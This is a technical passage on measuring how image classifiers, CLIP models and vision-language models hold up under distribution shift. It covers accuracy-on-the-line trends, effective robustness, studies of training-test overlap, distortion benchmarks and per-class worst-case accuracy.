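On CIFAR-10, the trend also failed to hold under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value to each pixel. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found the same for several changes to fine image detail, including pixelation. But when they trained models on noisy images, reference accuracy again predicted accuracy under noise well. A trend line is therefore more reliable when the models used to fit it and the candidate model were trained on images altered in the same way.

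The trend on ImageNet-A bends for a different reason. Its makers kept only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Two straight line segments fit the results fairly well, so a line fitted to weak models would predict the accuracy of strong ones poorly.

### Why the accuracies line up

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a simple model of two classes. The images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier separates them along some direction θ of length 1, and its accuracy satisfies

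probit(reference accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

A shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(reference accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so the last term is close to zero and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The remaining terms give a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have about 82% on shifted data.

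The argument requires that θ was chosen without knowledge of Δ. Pre-training on other images can supply that knowledge and place the model above the line. The argument also requires the spread to grow by the same factor in every direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in all directions changes the shape of their distribution. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that varied in the same directions as the images.

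Mania and Sra start from the fact that image classifiers tend to fail on the same images, and their argument does not assume bell curves. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that a weaker one does. The second model gains its extra 10 points from one set of images, and the third gains 10 more from another. If the shift changes the frequency of both sets by the same factor, the three models stay exactly on a line. If the first set grows to 40% of the test and the second disappears, the models can score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

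Both assumptions can be checked on data. In every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the better one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs the share was below 5%. The frequency of the relevant sets of images also changed only moderately in ImageNetV2. For models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, these facts guarantee an error of at most about 8 percentage points if the models' mistakes overlap as much as they do in most pairs. The actual errors were far smaller, so the theory explains why the accuracies must fall roughly on a line but not why they fit it so closely.

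### Effective robustness

Because better models usually do better on shifted images too, a high shifted accuracy alone doesn't show that a model handles the shift unusually well. Effective robustness removes the part that the trend predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a × probit(reference accuracy) + b)

The values of a and b come from a chosen set of baseline models. In the invented example, the line predicts 64% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 76% reference accuracy. The model's effective robustness is about 6 points if it scores 70% on the shifted data, and about −4 points if it scores 60%.

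Effective robustness can rise when a model gets worse. For example, suppose a model on the line scores 76% on the reference set and 64% on the shifted set. If random guesses replace its answers on half the images, its scores fall to 38% and 32%, because guesses among 1,000 classes are almost never right. The line predicts only about 26% shifted accuracy for a model with 38% reference accuracy, so the damaged model has gained about 6 points of effective robustness. The measure is therefore safest for comparing models with similar reference accuracy, and an engineer choosing between models should look first at shifted accuracy.

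### Why CLIP lay above ImageNet's line

The CLIP models, which OpenAI released in 2021, did not follow the line that fits ImageNet-trained models. Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP differed from them in many ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the prompts used to classify, and the training objective that pulls matching images and captions together.

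Earlier experiments had already suggested that the number of training images does not explain CLIP's effective robustness, because training on a random subset moves a model along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. To test whether captions explain it, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images with these captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. The caption-trained models reached only about 30% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison between the two kinds of training is stronger evidence about the effect of captions than the comparison with OpenAI's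 much larger model.

A second experiment used the kind of images CLIP trains on but removed nearly all the language. YFCC-15M is a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP models trained on it lie above the line for ImageNet-trained models. Fang and colleagues trained a network on these photographs without captions, then trained it to recognize the ImageNet classes using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one class. Its effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average over the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

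Prompts had a large effect on accuracy in over a hundred trials. But the prompts that seemed to add effective robustness did so by lowering accuracy, with about the same effect as mixing in random answers. Image-only models trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's also stayed near the old line. That left the source of the images as the main cause of CLIP's effective robustness. The experiments do not identify which property of web photographs matters. These photographs are usually described as "more diverse", but diversity is hard to measure.

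### How a second reference test set changes the verdict

Accuracy on ImageNet is a familiar score for a model trained on ImageNet, but a CLIP model learned from other images. An invented example shows what this does to effective robustness. Two models both score 64% on the shifted set:

| | ImageNet | Test set of web photographs | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ImageNet | 76 | 62 | 64 |
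| Model trained on web photographs | 70 | 70 | 64 |

The earlier line, drawn through ImageNet-trained models with ImageNet as the reference, predicts 57% for the web-trained model, which therefore gets 7 points of effective robustness. If an evaluator instead uses the web photographs as the reference and draws a line with slope 1 through the web-trained model, that line predicts about 56% for the ImageNet-trained model, which then gets 8 points. Each model looks robust when the reference test matches the other model's training data, because its score on that test is low for reasons unrelated to the shift.

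*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal in practice, comparing 36 ImageNet models with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M and using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The CLIP models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when the reference was ImageNet, but mostly below it when the reference was a test set made from YFCC photographs.

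Their remedy is to use both reference accuracies at once:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(first reference accuracy) + w₂ × logit(second reference accuracy) + b

The logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), stretches the scale much as the probit does. Shi and colleagues fitted the equation to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million image-caption pairs from the public LAION dataset, or on mixtures of the two. They made the second reference test set by labelling held-out LAION images automatically from their captions. Adding it improved the predictions most for drawings and other renditions:

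| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet only | R², both references | Mean error in points, ImageNet only | Mean error in points, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

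The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to zero. In a separate fit, the average for the YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

These zeros call for caution because the equation was fitted to the same models it was used to evaluate. A model's LAION accuracy relative to its ImageNet accuracy largely reveals which data it was trained on, so the second reference can remove almost any consistent difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. Models left out of the fit give a fairer test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, which supports the conclusion, but on ImageNet-R they still had 7.5 points. Models made by averaging the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model and its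 fine-tuned version still had 10.2 points on sketches. Shi and colleagues leave open whether those models count as robust, because their training distribution is unclear.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its training images, and Shi and colleagues find that little of the advantage remains after accounting for accuracy on images like those. They differ over whether to call such an advantage robustness. An engineer who has only ImageNet scores will still underestimate CLIP models' accuracy on shifted data by using the line fitted to ImageNet-trained models, and should fit a separate line to CLIP models or add a second reference score.

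The two-reference method requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. Neither method determines whether a model's training images included the shifted images or close copies of them.

Training on the reference task can also account for part of the gap between tests. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on its pictures. These networks lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its newer copy than CIFAR-10-trained networks with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but they still lost some. The remaining loss suggests that the new pictures are also harder for current models. Two zero-shot CLIP models lay only slightly above the line for the CIFAR-10-trained networks.

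### Weak prediction among variants of CLIP

A separate trend line for CLIP models is useful only if their accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall near a single line. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested 33 variants of three CLIP models, made by mixing each model's zero-shot weights with its weights after fine-tuning on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data much less accurately for these variants than for ordinary models.

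Fine-tuning probably explains much of this. It raises accuracy on ImageNet but reduces effective robustness, so two mixtures can have the same ImageNet accuracy but different accuracy on shifted images. Since all 33 variants come from three models, the result is stronger evidence about the effect of fine-tuning than about how well ImageNet accuracy would rank 33 independently trained CLIP models.

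Another measurement better predicted how accurate these CLIP variants were on shifted data. An image can be broken down into waves. Their strengths (amplitudes) describe the image's overall texture and contrast, while their positions (phases) carry most of the edges. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues replaced the amplitudes of one image with those of another in 100 small steps and recorded how soon and how erratically the model's prediction changed. For the CLIP variants, R² was often 0.9 or higher. The measurement was less useful for other models and shifts, and no single measurement in the study consistently predicted accuracy on shifted data.

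### When close test sets agree and distant ones do not

In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, the ImageNet accuracy of twelve self-supervised models had a correlation of only about 0.6 with their accuracy on renditions, sketches and adversarially chosen photographs. The models all used the same network design and were trained on ImageNet's images, so differences in training data cannot explain why the correlation was not higher.

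The contrast between close and distant variants is sharper among the best models, the seven of the twelve that score between 72.8% and 75.1% on ImageNet. The correlation between their ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracies, calculated from the published figures, is still 0.97, but the correlation between their ImageNet and renditions accuracies is about zero. DINO ranks first on ImageNet and seventh on renditions, while MoCo, 0.7 points behind on ImageNet, ranks first on renditions with 24.4% to DINO's 18.9%. Seven models is a small sample, and one outlier such as MoCo strongly affects the result, but ImageNet accuracy would not have helped anyone choose among these seven for drawings.

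The 0.6 for adversarial photographs deserves less weight. The twelve models' accuracies on that set run from 1.1% to 3.3%, too low for any of them to be usable on such pictures, and a difference of 1 percentage point is 75 of the 7,500 images. The photographs were selected because a network of the same design had failed on them.

### Negative trends

Sometimes the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this trend deliberately with satellite images. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of the data in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the correct label, and added label errors with a probability of 0.5. Among networks trained until they reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted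 data. The relation was positive without the label errors, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit the noisy labels completely.

The same pattern appeared in experiments with coloured handwritten digits when the share of wrong labels rose. The likely mechanism is that a network has to use irrelevant details to reproduce labels that the image does not support. These details can be harmless on familiar images because they vary around the same values as in training. A shift moves many of them together, and their small effects add up.

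Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If a classifier gives weight to k irrelevant features and the shift pushes against those weights on average, the total push grows in proportion to k, while its random variation grows only with √k. With enough such features, the shift overturns almost every correct answer with a small margin. In their simulations, adding training data also added wrong labels, which lowered accuracy on shifted data even as accuracy on familiar data rose.

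It is extreme for half of all labels to be wrong, and CLIP-type pre-training does not normally continue until a model reproduces every caption. The result is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a VLM for many rounds on its own carelessly labelled images. If the company compares only the final models on familiar images, it could pick the one that does worst elsewhere. It can check for this by using shifted images to test a few models saved earlier in training as well as the final ones.

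### Adapting the method to generative VLMs

The experiments above concern classifiers and CLIP-type models, so they are only indirect evidence about generative VLMs. An evaluator can draw the same plot for generative models but has to allow for guessing. On questions with four options, weak models score about 25% on both tests, whatever the shift, and this bends the lower end of the trend. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The evaluator can solve for k and fit the line to that:

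k = (4 × accuracy − 1) / 3

A score of 76% then becomes 68%, and 40% becomes 20%. Scoring with rotated options is another way to remove most lucky guesses.

Choosing a reference benchmark is hard because developers of many leading generative VLMs do not disclose their training data, so an evaluator often can't tell which benchmark is familiar to which model. Models from different developers may therefore fall on different lines relating reference accuracy to shifted accuracy. An evaluator can check for this by fitting the line without one developer's models, predicting those models' accuracy on shifted data, and seeing whether the errors mostly have the same sign. If they do, that developer's models need a separate line.

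### Whether robustness to one shift carries over to another

An engineer who has tested models on sketches may want to know whether the robust ones will also handle another kind of shift. Comparing accuracies on the two shifted sets is misleading, because models that are better overall tend to do better on both. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) use a partial correlation to remove the effect of overall model quality. They applied it to repeated measurements of language models during fine-tuning, but the calculation works equally well with a set of different VLMs.

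The evaluator first predicts each model's accuracy on shifted set A from its reference accuracy and records the error, actual minus predicted. This error is the model's effective robustness on A if the prediction comes from the baseline line. The evaluator does the same for shifted set B and then correlates the two lists of errors. With straight-line predictions, the result follows directly from the three ordinary correlations between A, B and the reference set R:

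partial correlation = (r(A,B) − r(A,R) × r(B,R)) / √[(1 − r(A,R)²)(1 − r(B,R)²)]

Suppose accuracy on A and accuracy on B correlate at 0.90. If each correlates at 0.95 with reference accuracy, their partial correlation controlling for reference accuracy is about −0.03, so reference accuracy explains all of their agreement. If each correlates at only 0.80 with reference accuracy, the partial correlation is 0.72, and a model that does better on A than its reference accuracy predicts will usually do so on B as well.

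Across the published accuracies of the twelve self-supervised models, the partial correlation between renditions and sketches is 0.99, and it barely changes when MoCo is left out. An engineer could therefore have used a test on sketches to predict almost perfectly which of these models handle renditions unusually well. The partial correlation between renditions and adversarial photographs is about −0.3, which cannot be distinguished from zero with twelve models.

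## Checking whether a shifted test set was new to the model

Sketches are shifted data for a model trained on ImageNet, because nearly all of ImageNet's training images are photographs. A CLIP model, however, is trained on images from across the web, where drawings are common. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is still a fair guide to its accuracy on other sketches. But the score is evidence of how accurate the model will be on unfamiliar images in general, such as those from a thermal camera, only if sketches were unfamiliar to it.

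### Copies, styles and objects

A test image can be familiar because the training set contains a copy of it, many images in the same style, or many images of the same object.

To find copies, an evaluator uses an image encoder to turn all training and test images into vectors, then looks for the training image closest to each test image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, ran this search on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They counted two images as near duplicates if the distance between their vectors was below 0.05, which also catches copies that were slightly shifted or cropped. Of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 (3.1%) had a near duplicate in LAION and only 18 had one in ImageNet's training set. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation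 photographs, 70 had a near duplicate in LAION and 1,336 had one in the training set. None of ObjectNet's 18,574 photographs had a near duplicate in either.

The same search is a poor way to find images that share a style, because the encoder's vectors reflect content as well as style. A sketch of a violin may lie closer to a photograph of a violin than to a sketch of a dog. It is better to label a few thousand training images by style, train a classifier on them, and run it over the whole collection.

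For objects, the evaluator can count how many training captions contain each class name or a synonym, since models tend to do better on concepts that appear often in their training data. Captions are imperfect evidence because "crane" may mean a bird or a machine, and the caption of a street photograph rarely mentions the traffic light. The evaluator can check a sample of the matching images to estimate how many contain the object. ImageNet-Sketch uses ImageNet's classes, which are mostly ordinary things that probably appear many times in web training data. Counting the captions that contain both "sketch" and "violin" gives a rough estimate of the number of violin sketches, which can be low even if both words are common.

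### Retraining CLIP without the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on images that were more similar to its training data. It recognised 35% of the sketches whose closest LAION image had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a copy in LAION. The model may have learned from the close matches, but plain, typical drawings may also be common on the web and easy to recognise. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP on altered training sets to test whether the close matches mattered.

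Researchers first removed redundant images from LAION, which left 199.8 million and hardly changed accuracy. They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, choosing those most similar to a test set, those least similar, or a random selection. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images than when they removed random ones. A model trained on only the 100 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch scored 50.2% on it, against 48.6% for a model trained on all 199.8 million. It is unlikely that the similar images were simply better training images for any task, because removing the images most similar to ImageNet's test sets raised accuracy on house numbers and handwritten digits in several cases.

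Removing 50 million images takes away far more than close matches. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore set a limit for each test image t, equal to its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, and deleted every LAION image above it:

delete x if s(t,x) > the largest s(t,y) among ImageNet training images y

Here s is cosine similarity between image vectors. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION. After the deletion, the closest training image was exactly as similar to each test image as it would be for a model trained on ImageNet. They trained a new CLIP model on each reduced set and one more on a set reduced for all six tests at once:

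| Test set | Images deleted for this test | Accuracy before | After deleting for this test | After deleting for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet validation | 0.38 million | 68.7 | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
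| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The deletion lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on sketches, 3.4 on renditions and almost nothing on the four sets of photographs. The trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% accuracy on sketches for a model with 68% on ImageNet. CLIP was about 36 points above that prediction before the deletion and still about 31 points above it afterwards. Copies alone probably accounted for less than the 5.4-point loss on sketches. If having a copy raised accuracy from 35% to 69% on 3.1% of the sketches, overall sketch accuracy would rise by only about 1 point.

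Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns more general features from a large and diverse dataset, but their experiment could not rule out that CLIP did well because it had seen a great many drawings. The similarity limit controls only the single closest image, and about 8.9 million LAION images remained whose similarity to a sketch was more than 90% of the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Even if sketches of dogs are deleted, a model can still learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats. There is some evidence that style matters, because deleting the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R to 69.4%, about as much as deleting the images closest to ImageNet-R itself.

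### Removing familiar images from the test instead

Each retraining run took several days on eight GPUs. Removing the test images that resemble the training data and scoring the same model again takes less computation. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) did this for OpenAI's CLIP in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, as part of their robustness benchmark, RoZ. They searched for similar images in YFCC100M, a public photo collection that forms part of CLIP's otherwise private training data. After they removed the matching test images, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs with artificially altered textures. They infer that overlap with the training data explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

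A drop in accuracy after removing test images with close matches on the web is weak evidence that the model benefited from seeing those matches, because removing images also changes how hard the test is. If the removed images are easier for every model, accuracy will fall even for a model that never saw the matches. Scoring an ImageNet-trained model on the same reduced test would show whether this is happening. The retraining experiment is also evidence against a benefit, since deleting LAION's closest matches to ImageNetV2 left accuracy on ImageNetV2 unchanged. However, OpenAI's training data may overlap more with ImageNetV2 than LAION does.

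Wang and colleagues also searched Google Images with photographs from ImageNetV2 and found very similar or identical pictures. So OpenAI could have collected these pictures, but the search doesn't show whether it did.

### Removing a whole style from the training data

Answering the question about style required a training set with no drawings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Collages and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous.

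They trained style classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the confidence threshold so high that 98% of the validation images classified as natural were natural. The classifier found only about 41% of the natural images at that threshold, but the purpose was to keep drawings out. The 57 million LAION images it selected became a training set called LAION-Natural. By the same strict standard, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The share was still at least 6.4% in the 2023 set reduced for all six tests, so the deletion had left most of the drawings in.

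The test sets needed cleaning too, since ImageNet-R and several others included images of the wrong style. The researchers then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and averaged their accuracy over the cleaned test sets:

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
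| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on randomly selected images, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio between the two models stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million. CLIP's high scores on sketches and paintings therefore come largely from training on such images, though the scores don't depend much on copies of the test images.

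Some ability carries over from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A model that had seen no drawings might score slightly below 17.8%, because the classifier's precision on held-out images was 95%. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million images would not be natural photographs, though many of these may be ambiguous images with few drawn elements.

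Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for other kinds of shift but tested only this one. Their method would work for night-time photographs or X-rays, which people can label reliably. It would be much harder to apply to ImageNet-A, whose images have no common look.

### Making images the web does not contain

A test designer can also create images so odd that the web has hardly any like them. ImageNet-C, a widely used test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital flaws to ImageNet photographs, no longer meets this standard. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these effects and easily found similar images. Wang and colleagues, however, had suspected that CLIP does poorly on ImageNet-C and other artificially altered images because its training data lacks such images. The search shows that LAION contains such images but not how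 common they are, so it doesn't fully settle the disagreement.

LAION-C applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. To check that the images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based classifier on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions:

| Distortion | Effect | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After |
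|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | patches of other images cover parts of the picture | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | bent line segments replace the picture | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | overlapping shapes cover the picture | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | parts of the picture and its colours shift out of place | 69.8 | 96.8 |
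| Luminance checkerboard | brightness alternates between squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Training on the distortions raised accuracy on them by 10 to 43 points and lowered accuracy on normal photographs by half a point. The gain directly measures how much training on a test's conditions can inflate its scores. LAION-C will also lose its value if developers start training on its distortions.

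Li and colleagues also cite, as evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, that accuracy across their 58 models levels off on ImageNet-C but still varies widely on LAION-C. This argument is partly circular, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Some of LAION-C's difficulty was also deliberate, since they adjusted the distortions until either people or one of the models did no better than chance at the highest strength.

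The other reason is that LAION is farther from LAION-C than from ImageNet-C by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of two collections' image vectors. The distances are about 70 and about 40, respectively. FID doesn't use accuracy, so it avoids the circularity, but it can miss a small share of familiar examples. If one LAION image in a thousand were a photo mosaic, the collection's mean and spread would hardly change, yet a training set of 400 million images would include 400,000 mosaics.

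Nineteen people also classified LAION-C's distorted images in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines. Most of the web-trained models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their results are not zero-shot scores. Cameras don't produce distortions like the mosaic of stickers, so LAION-C is a better test of how a model handles strange images in general than of how it will perform in a particular factory.

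### OODBench and the problem of choosing items by model

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar items among ordinary photographs. Their benchmark gives generative VLMs roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a bicycle, together with the negated versions. The photographs come from COCO and LVIS, two collections of everyday scenes, and from two collections of street scenes recorded for self-driving car research.

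Two models trained to match images and text, CLIP and BLIP-2, select the items. Each scores how well an image matches the name of an object labelled in it, and flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or another category scores higher. Pairs that both models flag form the hard set, and pairs that only one flags form the simple set. People then check a sample. Three older models were all less accurate on the hard set than on unflagged pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 65.1%, Gemini's fell from 91.1% to 63.5%, and InternVL2.5's fell furthest, from 91.7% to 58.5%.

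The flagged items may well be familiar to the models. The ranking rule, as written, flags every labelled category that does not score highest in its image, so in a street scene with five labelled kinds of object it flags at least four. The selection therefore consists largely of secondary objects. Lin and colleagues intend this, arguing that training emphasises the main object in a picture and neglects the rest. But a bicycle parked behind a bus is an ordinary sight, and a model may miss it because it is small or half hidden. They also mention that VLM developers often train on COCO, so photographs of this kind are probably familiar to many of the models.

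Using models to select the items makes the test partly circular. CLIP and BLIP-2 choose pairs that they match poorly, and models with similar weaknesses then do badly on them. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the ten models in the main comparison, even uses a CLIP image encoder. To see how much this matters, Lin and colleagues repeated the selection on COCO with other pairs of models:

| Tested model | CLIP and BLIP-2 select | BLIP-2 and GroupViT select | GroupViT and LiT select |
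|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| InternVL2 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemini | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.9 |

Swapping the selecting model changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the low scores don't depend on selecting with CLIP in particular. But all four selecting models learned to match images with text, so swapping one for another cannot remove a weakness they share.

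The choice of two selecting models is circular in another way. Lin and colleagues tried one to four and found that the tested VLMs generally scored lowest with two. They took the low scores as a sign that these items came closest to being unfamiliar to VLMs. For models with secret training data, they also treated the drop in accuracy as evidence that the items were unfamiliar, but items that are merely harder would produce the same drop.

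OODBench's comparison with known training data doesn't rely on accuracy. OODBench estimates the share of pairs, selected by the same rules, that match something in a model's training data, and counts the pairs as new to that model if the share is reliably below 5%. In its example, 49 of 50 models pass. This means that few of the pairs match those models' training data, but similar street scenes could still be common there. OODBench is useful for measuring how often a VLM overlooks secondary or oddly shaped objects. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, an evaluator would need familiar and unfamiliar items that people find equally hard, selected by a criterion such as camera or place rather than by a model's score.

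### When the training data are secret

When a developer has not disclosed a model's training data, outside evaluators can search LAION, as a stand-in for the public web, for copies of the test images or for their styles or objects. A match is reason to suspect that the model trained on similar images, but finding none is only weak evidence that the test set was new, because developers may also use licensed or private images.

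The safest way to rule out copies is to take new photographs and never publish them. An engineer choosing a model for a warehouse can photograph its shelves with the cameras that the system will use, over several days and in different lighting. Because these images come from the warehouse where the model will be used, the score is relevant whether or not the model has seen other warehouses. New photographs are not enough to test how well the model performs in unfamiliar settings, because a new picture of a coffee mug on a table still shows a familiar object in a familiar style.

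Private archives, such as a factory's inspection images, are cheaper to use than new photographs and often include rare faults that would take years to photograph again. The evaluator should find out whether a supplier or research partner has ever published any of the images. Sending them to a hosted model can also expose them. The evaluator should first check whether the provider may keep them for training, because they would then no longer be a safe test of that provider's next model.

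When private images are not available, testers can use pictures created after the model's training ended, which cannot have been in its training data. The upload date is not a reliable guide to when a picture was created, because people often upload old photographs again. Developers may continue training after the cut-off date they announce, so it is safer to use pictures created after the model's release and to record the exact version tested.

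A model may score lower on newer pictures because they are harder, even if it wasn't trained on the older ones. A second model with an earlier training cut-off can serve as a control. Suppose model A's training ended in December 2024 and model B's in December 2025. On pictures from 2025, A scores 70% and B scores 80%. On pictures from 2026, which neither model can have trained on, A scores 68% and B scores 72%. A's 2-point drop suggests that the newer pictures are slightly harder. B drops by 8 points, so about 6 points of its score on the 2025 pictures may come from training on them or closely related material. With 1,000 pictures from each year, the standard error of this estimate is up to about 3 points, so a smaller difference could easily be chance.

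Evaluators can also check a generative VLM by asking it the questions without the images. If the model scores well above chance, it may have memorised the answers, or the wording may reveal them. In both cases, evaluators should replace the affected questions, because answering them correctly does not show that the model can read the image.

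## Breaking the average down by class, concept and group

Overall accuracy does not show which pictures a model gets wrong, even on photographs that no model has seen. An evaluator who has stored every answer can find out with little extra work by grouping the answers by class, by how common each object is in training data, by combination of label and background, or by country.

### Ten classes at zero

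ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, sorted the answers of one of OpenAI's CLIP models by class. With bare class names as captions, the model scored 64.1% overall and 0% on ten classes. Lifting all ten to 64.1% would raise the overall accuracy by only

(10 / 1,000) × 64.1 = 0.64 points

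The same model gains 2.7 points, four times as much, when the captions change from "tiger" to "A photo of a tiger". So a developer who looks only at the average will work on the captions and may never notice the ten classes.

Shao and colleagues measure the bottom of the list with worst-k accuracy, the mean of the k lowest class accuracies:

| Captions | Overall | Worst 10 classes | Worst 100 classes |
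|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 64.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| "A photo of a ..." | 66.8 | 3.2 | 20.9 |
| Many templates combined | 68.2 | 1.2 | 21.3 |

Combining templates, the usual way to get the best average, raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points over the single template but lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes by 2 points, or ten of their 500 photographs. A larger CLIP model with the single template reached 73.5% overall, almost 7 points more than the smaller one, but averaged 2.8% on its worst ten classes.

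An accuracy of zero doesn't explain itself. The model may be unable to tell two similar animals apart, or the caption may be a poor description of what the pictures show. To find out which other class is winning, Shao and colleagues compute a margin for each class:

margin(i) = mean similarity of class i's images to their own caption − highest mean similarity of those images to another class's caption

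A negative margin means that a class's images lie closer, on average, to another class's caption, which the calculation identifies. An evaluator can look at both sets of pictures and decide whether to rewrite a caption, merge the two classes or give up on the distinction. Shao and colleagues had a language model write fuller descriptions for the classes with the lowest margins and gave more weight to templates with better margins. This raised accuracy to 5.2% on the worst ten classes and 24.0% on the worst hundred, still far too low for anyone who needs those classes.

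### Concepts that are rare in training data

One suspected cause of such failures is that the training data contains few examples of the object. To test this, researchers have to count how often the object appears in hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs that have no class labels.

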